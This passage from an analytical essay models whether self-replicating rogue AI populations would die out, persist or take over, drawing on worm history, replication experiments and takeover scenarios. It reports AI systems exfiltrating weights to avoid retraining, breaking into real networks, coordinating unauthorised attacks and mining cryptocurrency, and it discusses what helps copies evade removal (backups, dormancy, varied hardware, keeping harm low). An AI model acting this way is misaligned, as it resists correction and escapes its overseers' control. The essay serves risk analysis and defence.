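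The supply of machines also runs out. At eight copies a day per unit, a population starting from one would pass a hundred million in less than three days if machines were unlimited, so no estimate of λ from a small test can hold for that long.

The number of replication attempts depends on a system's inclination to copy itself as well as its ability. The UK AI Security Institute's measure of replication skills rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but Air and colleagues cite its finding that no model attempted to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations. Other researchers have provoked such attempts. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. A person could also release a worm on purpose, and the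 model's inclinations would then matter only if it refused.

### How long ordinary infections last

A unit's average lifetime matters as much as its birth rate. Suppose a population on household devices would double every three days if nobody removed anything. Its birth rate λ would then be 0.23 per day (ln 2 divided by 3), so R is above 1 only if units last more than 4.3 days on average. Some ordinary malware lasts longer than that on average, and some is removed sooner.

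The Mirai worm of 2016 infected home cameras and routers. It was stored only in their working memory, so restarting a device removed it. The number of infected devices still doubled about every 75 minutes at first, then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. Individual infections didn't need to last long because the worm could quickly reinfect a cleaned device.

Conficker, which appeared in 2008, lasted on neglected computers. In 2009 a group of companies and researchers took over the internet addresses from which it received instructions. Six years later, Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology still counted nearly a million infected machines. If the number had fallen steadily from ten million, the average infection would have lasted about 2.6 years. (The true figure may be lower, since the worm was still infecting some new machines.)

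Companies find intruders faster than that. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days from a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. This figure covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found, and it includes ransomware attacks, in which the intruders announce themselves. It also measures the time to detection, not removal.

Takedowns of whole botnets, which are networks of infected devices under common control, have had mixed results. In January 2021 police from several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, and in April they used those servers to remove the malware from infected computers, but Emotet returned in November. GameOver Zeus's infected machines passed instructions to one another instead of relying on a single central server. Authorities and security companies still broke it up in 2014, and it never regained its former size.

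### What differs for AI

Most takedowns work by cutting infected devices off from the people who control them. The malware often stays on the devices, as Conficker did, but it no longer receives useful commands. An AI copy that carries its own weights doesn't need commands, so defenders would have to remove or isolate the copies themselves.

Not every copy can reason on its own. In the Toronto network, only five of the 33 computers counted as having a graphics processor, and copies on the others were designed to send their reasoning to machines that had one. Guan and colleagues stress that the worm could switch to another such machine if one disappeared. But if defenders removed all of them, the remaining copies could not reason, so the number of infected devices can greatly overstate the number of independent units.

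The TV boxes have a similar weakness. If a model needs all 15 boxes and each lasts 30 days on average, the first one fails after two days on average. A population on such devices would need spare boxes to replace those that fail and take over their pieces of the model. The Chinese report uses Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, to illustrate the possible scale. At 15 boxes per copy, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies, but their combined output would equal that of only about 40 high-end Nvidia chips.

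AI could also make infections harder to prevent. Ordinary worms rely on a fixed list of weaknesses, so repairing those stops their spread. The Toronto worm instead looked for whatever weakness each machine had. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. Given the published information about those flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Surviving copies might also reinfect a repaired machine through a different weakness.

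A running AI model uses far more memory, electricity and processing power than a typical bot. The owner of an expensive server is likely to notice that someone else is using it, while the owner of an old TV box may not. Copies might therefore last longest on devices like the TV box, where they reproduce most slowly.

### What security experts dispute

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts argue that a large model's size would make its copying easier to notice, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, thinks it is currently infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate because it needs so much hardware.

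This objection is strong for the largest models and weaker for small ones. Qwen3.5-122B is about 119 gigabytes. Sending it would take 16 minutes over a company connection of one gigabit per second and 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. An 8-billion-parameter model can be compressed to about five gigabytes, which the same home connection could send in just over half an hour. Even an upload of that size is unusual for a TV box, and the Chinese report lists such traffic among the warning signs that internet providers could watch for.

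Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine on networks where people already work with AI models. They also compare the 30 to 60 minutes that a copy takes with the median detection time of ten days for human intruders. Those intruders often try to stay hidden, however, and a population that doubled every hour would probably attract attention much sooner. The Toronto worm left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for, but Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of concealment and warn that an attacker might add one.

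Other critics object to the test environments. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares many of them to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results in a real company with even moderate monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warns in the same article that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

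Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, made this criticism of the Anthropic study more sharply. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Nolan reports that Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed".

Kurtzer is right that the study did not demonstrate a self-sustaining population, and Zhou and Freeman do not claim that it did. The complaint about unlocked machines applies less to the Palisade and Toronto experiments, in which the agents had to break in by themselves. But those researchers planted the weaknesses and list the lack of defences as a limitation. The experiments are good evidence that current models can carry out every step of replication, but they provide little evidence about λ on a defended network. Nobody has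 published a comparable test with active defenders.

### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

No self-sustaining rogue AI population seems to have been reported by early December 2026. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Zhou and Freeman's statement from October: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

In four cases in 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

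A break-in is only one step towards replication and doesn't by itself add a unit in Crawley and Tanaka's model. The incidents make break-ins on real networks look more plausible, but they don't measure λ or how long a copy would survive. The search covered only Anthropic's own tests and training, so it could not have found open-weight models running on other people's machines.

A rogue population could begin inside an AI company instead. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, concluded in a 2026 report that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to operate small rogue deployments there, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Such a deployment would have powerful hardware nearby, which could raise its birth rate. But the company can shut that hardware down, so the deployment's units might also disappear much faster than copies scattered across neglected devices.

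The lack of known rogue populations doesn't establish that R is below 1. Few systems may have tried to replicate, and a population that died out within days might leave no public trace. One that spread slowly on neglected devices might also go unnoticed for some time.

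## How likely is a small rogue AI population to be wiped out?

Nobody knows R for a rogue AI population, so we can calculate its extinction probability only for assumed values of R. The next table uses the birth-death formula, (1/R)^n, where n is the number of copies running at the start.

| R | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 91% | 39% | 0.007% |
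| 2 | 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.00001% | practically 0 |

Luck matters mainly in the first column and in the row for R = 1.1. With a hundred copies, survival depends almost entirely on whether R is above 1, and the laboratory results are compatible with values well above and well below 1.

The formula assumes that copies live and die independently, that R stays constant, and that a population with no running copies is gone for good. Each assumption is doubtful for AI, and dropping them can raise or lower the estimated chance that the population is wiped out.

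### Repeated escapes

At R = 1.1, a single escaped copy founds a lasting population about 9% of the time. If twenty copies escape independently, all of them fail with probability (1/1.1)^20, or 15%, so at least one founds a lasting population about 85% of the time. These odds are the same whether the escapes happen on one day or over ten years, as long as R stays the same. The first seven escapes would all fail about half the time, which could make the danger look smaller than it is.

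Air and colleagues distinguish AI agents that replicate on their own initiative from worms that people release on purpose. An advanced model acting alone would have to get its weights out of the company or recreate them, and it might then need specialised hardware. A person with an open-weight model already has the weights and can try again after every failure. Air and colleagues expect that even people with few resources may soon be able to release such a worm. It is therefore easier to imagine twenty deliberate releases than twenty separate escapes by a company's best model.

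Repeated escape attempts raise the chance of at least one success by less if they all face the same unknown conditions. Suppose R is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.1, and is the same for every escape. A single escape then has a 4.5% chance of success. Twenty escapes have a 43% chance of at least one success, compared with 61% if R were drawn separately for each, because there is a 50% chance that R is 0.8 and every escape fails.

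Known failures are informative in this case too, and twenty of them lower the probability that R is 1.1 from 50% to 13%. That reassurance lasts only while the models and defences stay much the same, because twenty failures by older models are weak evidence about a new model that breaks into computers several times as often.

### One patch can remove many copies

Copies of one model have the same weights, and they may also use the same software and produce similar network traffic. A patch or detection method that works against one copy may therefore work against most of them.

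To see how much this matters, suppose that a copy lasts one month on average in ordinary conditions. In addition, there is a 5% chance each month that defenders find a method that removes 99% of all running copies at once. Each copy has its own 1% chance of being missed. The extinction probabilities become approximately:

| R between mass removals | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
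| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 62% | 16% | 6% |
| 5 | 25% | 3% | 0.6% |

The biggest change is at R = 1.1, where the population grows by about 10% a month. It therefore needs 46 months to recover from a 99% loss, but mass removals come about every 20 months. Even a hundred copies, which were practically safe before, are now certain to die out, although this could take a few years. With R = 2 the population recovers in less than five months, and with R = 5 in about five weeks. The main danger for these faster-growing populations is a mass removal soon after the start, which could reduce a hundred copies to one or none.

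If the method missed no AIs, a population of any size would have a 46% chance of being wiped out within a year and a 95% chance within five years, even if it would otherwise grow quickly.

The share of a population that one method could remove depends on where the copies run. Crawley and Tanaka recount that in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, AI agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure and used it to share discoveries about vulnerabilities and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems. If all the agents depend on one company's computers, the company can easily remove them together once it notices them.

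Copies on many kinds of device are harder to remove with a single patch. For example, a patch for one manufacturer's TV boxes would leave the copies on other devices untouched. In tests by Zhou and Freeman, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

*AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) lists a less uniform internet as one reason large computer worms became rarer. This variety hinders an AI worm less if the worm can adapt to each machine. It also gives the worm some protection, because no single patch closes every route. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) describes this kind of malware, in which AI makes decisions that human hackers traditionally made. The copies may still share a detectable pattern of behaviour, even on different machines.

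### When zero copies is not the end

A stored AI model can start running again even after the last running copy has disappeared. A dormant copy uses no processor time and need not send any traffic, so it is harder for defenders to notice. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could download its weights again from a public hub instead of carrying them. Cleaning every infected computer would then leave the model freely available.

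Suppose that whenever the last running copy disappears, there is a chance b that a backup later starts one new copy. Let q be the chance that a line starting from one copy dies out, and Q the chance that the population eventually disappears for good. It has to die out once, and then either no backup starts or the restarted population also disappears for good:

Q = q × (1 − b + b·Q)

which gives

Q = q·(1 − b) / (1 − q·b).

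At R = 1.1, a population that starts from a single copy has a 91% chance of dying out for good if it has no backups. That chance falls to 83% if backups restart the population after half of all extinctions, and to 50% if they restart it after nine in ten.

Backups make a population with R below 1 permanent only if restarts never stop. At R = 0.8 and b = 0.9, there are on average ten separate outbreaks in total. Defenders might mistake these for a single population they couldn't kill, even though each outbreak was bound to die out.

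The formula probably overstates the value of backups, because it gives every restart the same chance of success. A restarted copy may be stopped by the same patch that removed its predecessors. Its chances would be better if defenders had relaxed in the meantime or someone had improved the model. Dormancy also slows growth, since an idle copy makes no new ones. A population with R = 5 could still grow fast with half its copies idle, but one with R = 1.1 could not.

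In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models did well at tasks such as using cloud providers' websites, but struggled to copy themselves onto rented computers and keep their access. Models that can obtain a computer but can't keep it would have a high loss rate even without an active defender.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test closer to the situation of a population under attack, because running copies are lost during the experiment. An automated process periodically shuts down some of the services that AI agents have deployed, and the researchers check whether the agents replicate themselves in response. Unlike a human defender, however, a program that shuts down services to free up resources doesn't study the copies or search for their backups.

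### Growth before discovery, decline afterwards

Defenders can't hunt for a population they don't know about, so its loss rate will probably rise once they discover it. Suppose an undiscovered population starts with ten copies. Each makes 0.15 new copies a day on average and has a 10% daily chance of disappearing for ordinary reasons, such as an owner replacing a device. Each copy then makes an average of 1.5 new copies before it disappears (R = 1.5). The population doubles about every two weeks and reaches an average of 200 copies after 60 days.

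Defenders then discover the population and triple the loss rate, which reduces R to 0.5. Extinction is certain if they can sustain that loss rate. The next table shows how long extinction takes, starting from the average population size at discovery.

| Time before discovery | Average number of copies | Even chance that all are gone after | 95% chance that all are gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 200 | 33 days | 51 days |
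| 120 days | 4,000 | 53 days | 71 days |
| 180 days | 81,000 | 73 days | 91 days |

Each extra 60 days before discovery makes the population twenty times larger but adds only 20 days to the clean-up. The population can do much more damage in the meantime, but the delay doesn't change whether it is eventually wiped out.

This conclusion depends on the defenders expanding their effort in proportion to the number of copies. If they can instead remove only 40 a day, on top of the ordinary losses, the population tends to outgrow their effort once it passes 800 copies, which takes about 88 days. If they discover it on day 60, when it has 200 copies, they eliminate it in about six days on average. By day 120 it has 4,000 copies, which make more new ones each day than the defenders can remove.

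Some defences, such as automatic updates and millions of device owners, can act on many copies at once, but a team of specialists can investigate only so many computers a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere once a population is running across many organisations. It recommends that organisations cap the number of agents they deploy, the resources those agents can use and their total spending. Such caps could keep a population small even before anyone realises it is out of control.

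Defenders may notice an attack before they know that AI agents are behind it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials during a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, set about a week later. The organisers chose that interval for the scenario, so it isn't an estimate of how long attribution would take. But RAND reports that participants needed proper attribution to shape an international response, and during a week's delay a population that doubled daily would grow 128-fold.

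Defenders also have to weigh the damage their own measures would cause. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a global internet shutdown, high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and specialised AI that would hunt the rogue system. The paper considers these as responses to an imminent and catastrophic threat. Few governments would shut down the internet to remove a few hundred copies sending spam. A population might therefore last longer by doing little harm, because removing it would not justify the damage.

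### Could the population improve?

R could also rise after discovery if some copies find a way around the defences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies better at evading detection, earning money or resisting interference would gradually replace the others.

This changes the example above, in which late discovery hardly affected the outcome. With R = 0.5, the 200 copies discovered on day 60 will make about 200 more before they all disappear. Suppose one new copy in a thousand differs in a way that gives it R = 2 despite the defences. Each such copy has a 50% chance of founding a lasting line, so the chance that at least one does is about 10%. If discovery comes on day 120, the declining population makes about 4,000 further copies, and the chance rises to 87%. These figures leave out any resistant copies that existed before discovery, which would raise the chances further.

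Ecologists call this evolutionary rescue. It happens in bacteria because copying errors produce new variants. Exact copies of a model's weights don't vary this way, so one in a thousand could be far too high. But AI systems can change on purpose. They might write better instructions for later copies, as the small model in Zhou and Freeman's experiment did, or replace their weights with those of a newer model. One copy could then pass an improvement to all the others, so the improvement wouldn't need many generations to spread.

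### Why researchers disagree about survival

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR examined the whole path from escape to large-scale growth and found no decisive barrier to such growth. It estimated that AI agents with 5% of the business email fraud market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could use shell companies to obtain hardware, or buy ordinary gaming processors. To avoid a shutdown, they could spread their copies over a network of hidden computer clusters.

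In the birth-death model, the money and hardware would raise the rate of new copies, while the hidden clusters would lower the rate of loss. But METR's researchers disagreed about whether a rogue population would reach a large scale. Even if no single barrier is decisive, several smaller ones can together have the same effect. If five separate obstacles each halve the rate at which copies multiply, R falls by a factor of 32.

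METR's later work has focused on AI companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester in METR's 2026 study spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining being an evil version of Claude and trying to find a way to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. Copies inside a company that can switch off the hardware survive mostly by staying unnoticed, so the study doesn't resolve the earlier disagreement about growth outside such companies.

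Assessments of AI's abilities have also changed quickly. In 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* noted that GPT-5 could complete software tasks lasting a little over two hours about half the time, and suggested that replication would require tasks lasting weeks. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found a large gap between laboratory demonstrations and an AI system that could robustly resist being shut down. A few months later, the Palisade and Toronto experiments showed that models could already make chains of working copies on poorly defended machines, which was more of an advance in copying than in surviving a determined defence.

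Zhou and Freeman argue that defenders would struggle to stop a population spread across household devices, since it wouldn't depend on any central point that they could disable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over internet infrastructure through persistent botnets, as Crawley and Tanaka note. The lack of a central point rules out the easiest kind of takedown, but it doesn't guarantee that R is above 1. The population may still shrink as owners restart, repair and replace their devices. Defenders also broke up GameOver Zeus, even though its machines didn't rely on one central server.

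In October 2024, Rohlf thought autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. One reason was that no existing model could find and exploit weaknesses well enough, which is no longer true. Rohlf's other reasons hold up better. Defenders have become faster at repairing weaknesses and at cutting worms off from their controllers. Attackers often can't study a remote system closely enough to break into it reliably, and a worm's repeated actions make it easier to notice. Rohlf also expects AI to help defenders much more than attackers, since defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses first.

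Rohlf is less sceptical that an AI agent could earn enough money to keep running. Legitimate online work would probably be enough, and a single reward for reporting a software flaw could pay for several months of computing. Training new models would cost far more, and the crimes that might pay for it would attract the police. An agent could also cut its costs by running a less accurate version of itself. Live Science mentions a possible example of an AI agent seeking income. According to scientists linked to Alibaba, an experimental agent escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

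A copy that covers its running costs may still earn too little to multiply, however. Suppose a copy earns $30 a day and pays $24 a day to rent its hardware. If setting up another copy costs $120, the $6 surplus pays for one every 20 days, so R is above 1 only if copies last more than 20 days on average. If competition cuts earnings by a sixth, to $25 a day, the surplus falls to $1 and copies must last six times as long, or more than 120 days on average.

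Competition of this kind is likely because legitimate businesses can sell the same AI work without hiding. Some AI researchers also doubt that a hidden population could improve as fast as the leading laboratories, which have far more computing power. If those researchers are right, defenders would search with steadily better models for copies that had stayed the same. The population's R would fall over time unless the copies could switch to newer open-weight models as companies released them.

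## Could a surviving rogue AI population prevail by luck?

A rogue AI population could survive for years without controlling anything important, as the Conficker worm did after its makers abandoned it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. The infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. Some internet providers may have ignored the worm because they considered it harmless, a protection that an AI population would lose if it tried to gain power.

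Prevailing means gaining lasting control that humans cannot reverse, which is a much stronger outcome than surviving. In a battle to the finish, a side that survives has also won, because its enemy is gone. But the birth-death process has only one absorbing state, extinction, so a population counts as surviving whether it runs on a few thousand old TV boxes or governs the world.

To prevail, a population would need several things that a botnet lacks:

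- power over something people can't do without, such as electricity, money or weapons
- enough agreement among its copies to use that power for a common purpose
- a way to stop people from switching it off or rebuilding what they have lost
- a lasting supply of electricity, chips and repairs, from its own robots or from people who work for it

The last of these could take the longest. In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a fully self-sufficient AI population, which could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human died. It would have to keep power stations running, mine quartz and make it into chips, and build and repair the robots that do this work.

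Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about when AI could do without humans. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Lee argues that today's robots are clumsy and break down too soon, and that much of the knowledge in chip factories exists only in workers' heads. Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

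A rogue AI population might not need robots for everything. Cotra points out that AI systems could firmly control the world while people still did essential physical work. Lee thinks AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but that this would take tens of millions of people. A few lucky break-ins can't supply a workforce of that size or a chip industry. At most, luck could give the population an opening that it would still need the ability to exploit.

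### Many encounters or a few

Suppose the contest consists of very many separate encounters, such as attempts to take over a computer or to remove a copy of the AI from one. If luck affects each encounter independently, then under the square-root rule a heavily outnumbered side has almost no chance of winning by luck alone.

A rogue population could be heavily outnumbered. Even two million hijacked TV boxes would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end chips, and AI companies own millions of those chips. Computing power is only a rough measure of strength, but to match its opponent, a force outnumbered 25,000 to one would need units 25,000 times as effective under the linear law and more than 600 million times as effective under the square law.

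Luck matters much more if a few events decide everything. Suppose that whoever wins the majority of encounters wins the contest, and that the AI population wins each encounter with probability 0.3. If there is only one encounter, its chance of winning the contest is 30%. If there are five, it has to win at least three, and its chance is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

With 25 encounters it has to win at least 13, and its chance is about 2%.

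In the last column of the table, some of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how capable the AI is, rather than from luck. The AI has a one-in-four chance of being unexpectedly capable and winning 90% of encounters. Otherwise it wins 10%. Its chance of winning a single encounter is still 30%, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

| Number of encounters | AI wins each with probability 0.3 | AI's capability unknown beforehand |
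|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 25% |
| 25 | 2% | 25% |
| 101 | 0.001% | 25% |

When the AI's capability is unknown, its overall chance of prevailing stays at about 25% however long the contest lasts. Like the odds for a misjudged weapon, this figure reflects people's uncertainty about the AI's capability, so a second long contest with the same AI would almost certainly end the same way.

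An early defeat for humans should therefore alarm people more when nobody knows how capable the AI is, because a surprising win would mostly be evidence of capability, as Pizarro's was. If the AI wins the first of 25 encounters, its overall chance of winning rises from 1.7% to 3.1% in the middle column, but from 25% to 75% in the last column.

Even great uncertainty about r may not give a tiny force much chance. Suppose the middle estimate of r is 1, but the logarithm of r has a standard deviation of 3, so values of 20 or 1/20 would not be surprising. Under the square law, a large force outnumbered ten to one then has a 6% chance of winning. At a thousand to one, its chance is about two in a million under the square law and 1% under the linear law.

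The winner could also be decided by a rule other than a majority. If the AI has a 30% chance of winning each of five encounters, its overall chance is only 0.2% if it must win all five, but 83% if one win is enough. The single-win rule fits a situation where gaining control is permanent but failing is not. If a population survived its failures and had an independent 1% chance of taking control at each attempt, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. But a failed attempt to seize something important would alert defenders, so later attempts would probably have a lower chance of success.

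None of these examples gives a basis for the 0.3 or the 1%. A 30% chance of winning a decisive encounter is high for a side that is supposed to be much weaker, so anyone who uses it has assumed a lot about what the AI can do.

### If the two sides are not armies

Lanchester models assume two known sides that try to destroy each other. A rogue AI population might instead hide, trade with people or recruit them, and its opponents might be divided or unaware that it exists. Guerrilla wars and revolts share some of these features, and military researchers have adapted Lanchester's equations to both.

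Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, describes a model in which guerrillas aim at soldiers, who have to fire back blindly. The guerrillas then need only half the strength that the square law would require, so a force outnumbered ten to one needs r = 50 for an even fight instead of r = 100.

The advantage is this small because blind fire in the model starts out as effective as aimed fire. If soldiers instead fired at random into a city of a million people that hid a thousand guerrillas, only about one shot in a thousand would hit a guerrilla. Good hiding can therefore protect a small force for a very long time. It also makes an even fight easier to reach, but if luck affects each loss separately, the square-root rule still holds and hiding doesn't increase the effect of luck in a large contest.

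Recruitment changes the conclusions more. In another model in Kress's review, the state's misdirected fire kills civilians, and their deaths drive others to join the guerrillas. If one person joins for every four civilian casualties, the state can eradicate the guerrillas only if its intelligence is good enough to direct more than a fifth of its fire at known targets. Otherwise it can at best contain them, whatever the starting numbers. Even with that intelligence, the state loses if the guerrillas start above a threshold size and wins only if they start below it.

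For AI, the equivalent of a civilian casualty might be a shutdown that damages an ordinary business, whose owner then refuses to cooperate with the defenders. Nobody knows how often that would happen. In this model, a small force can survive against any number of opponents, but a state that keeps the guerrillas contained still governs the country.

*Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) models a conflict in which both sides depend on the support of a divided population and their initial force sizes don't affect who wins. A side with the support of 10% of the population can avoid defeat only if it recaptures friendly areas at least nine times as effectively as its enemy captures them. This is enough for a stalemate, but to win, the side must also be more than nine times as effective as its enemy in hostile areas.

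If people switch their support to whichever side seems to be winning, the model has no stable stalemate, and one side eventually gains everybody's support. Early luck could then decide the outcome, but only for a side already close to the tipping point. The model has not predicted real revolts reliably. In June 2011, Atkinson and colleagues thought a long stalemate was the most likely outcome in Libya, but the rebels took the capital about two months later.

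A small force has more influence when its opponents are fighting each other. Kress also reviews a square-law model of three sides that can choose their targets freely. If all units are equally good, one side can be sure of winning only if it outnumbers the other two combined. Otherwise, all three are destroyed in the model. Ten units have no realistic chance against a united force of 90, but if the 90 are split into two hostile forces of 45, the ten can decide which one wins by joining it. The combined force of 55 would beat the other 45 and have about 32 units left.

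The ten would still be junior partners in the victory. A rogue AI population that helped one country against another might be in the same position. It could gain protection and computing power but not control, although a capable population could use those resources later.

Defenders can also use AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has considered the assumption that humans with trustworthy AI could copy whatever strategy an untrustworthy AI used to gain influence. If they could, a rogue population with a tiny share of the world's resources would have no reason to expect that share to grow. The assumption fails for strategies that only one side is willing to use, such as releasing a deadly pathogen. It also fails if the defenders don't have trustworthy AI of similar ability.

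AI could also gain control without any fighting. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and AI as two parties bargaining over resources. Bargaining guarantees each party only what it would have if no deal were reached, and for humans this could be less than they had before AI existed. Humans could therefore accept a peaceful deal that leaves them worse off than if they had never built AI.

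Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive, so people need only a tenth of the world's resources to be as well off as before. Suppose also that a tenth is enough to keep human labour and institutions working. If the AI would lose more than 10% of its output without human help, both sides can gain from a deal, even if the AI doesn't care about people. Once it needs no human help, such a deal exists only if people can inflict losses on the AI greater than 10% of what it could produce with all the resources.

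This would be a way to prevail without luck, since it depends on a lasting change in what each side can do without the other. Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that human leverage declines as AI becomes more capable. The argument also applies better to AI systems that run much of the economy than to a small rogue population, because people could refuse to deal with a small population without losing much.

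### What a takeover would take

Some writers on AI risk think a single capable system could escape, hide, and expand until nobody could stop it. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems wouldn't need to be much more capable than humans, because they could come to outnumber us and have more resources. Lanchester's equations can explain a victory by superior numbers without luck. But reaching those numbers would take an enormous amount of computing power, which a population on hijacked household devices would first have to acquire.

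In Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, an AI takes over a billion devices through one software flaw, uses them to become far more capable, and kills everyone within a month. The flaw is an example of shared luck because it exposes all the devices at once.

Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* tells a longer story about a system called U3, which escapes unnoticed while another copy continues to work inside the company that built it. U3 stirs up a conflict between the United States and China, then releases engineered pathogens in 30 major cities. It has already vaccinated criminal groups and cults, which help it rebuild industry faster than the other survivors can. U3 wins even though the conflict doesn't become the full nuclear war it hoped for, so its plan doesn't need every event to go its way. Clymer calls the story a worst nightmare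 and "not a prediction".

Michael Vermeer of RAND is more sceptical. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he asks what AI would need to kill every human and concludes that this would be very hard but not impossible. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, and a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

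Vermeer lists four things that the AI would need together:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without human support

Vermeer also argues that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. If each of the four requirements had an independent 30% chance of being met, all four would be met only 0.8% of the time. But they are probably not independent, because a system that can take over chemical plants is more likely to be good at deceiving people. If one underlying ability determined all four, the chance of meeting them all would be 30%.

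A rogue AI could prevail without causing human extinction. According to one reply in the discussion of Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, humans who had lost control would probably never regain it, so an AI could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. If that is right, the AI would not need the first and last items on Vermeer's list at the time of the takeover, but it would still need power over physical systems and enough secrecy or human help to gain that power.

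In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, escaped AI systems survive but don't take over. They number about 100,000 by November 2026 and a million in early 2027. In November, 70% focus on earning money and 20%, many with government resources, focus on cyberwarfare. Only 3% have destructive goals, partly because defenders go after the most harmful systems first. The story ends with two power blocs coexisting under a treaty. The scenario's first dates now look too early, since there is still no known self-sustaining rogue population.

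The story is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In one of the original's two endings, AI wins without having to survive as a small population on stolen machines, because the company that built it and the US government rely on it and give it more and more power. The writers developed the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they started again many times until it seemed plausible. This method is good for finding gaps in a story but not for estimating its probability.

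In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, escaped systems stay marginal as long as AI companies and governments have better AI. In Clymer's and Gwern's stories, the escaped system is more capable than anything its opponents have, and Clymer's U3 also has a copy inside a leading company. In all three, the ending depends largely on the capabilities the writer chose, and no small population wins through a long run of luck in independent encounters.
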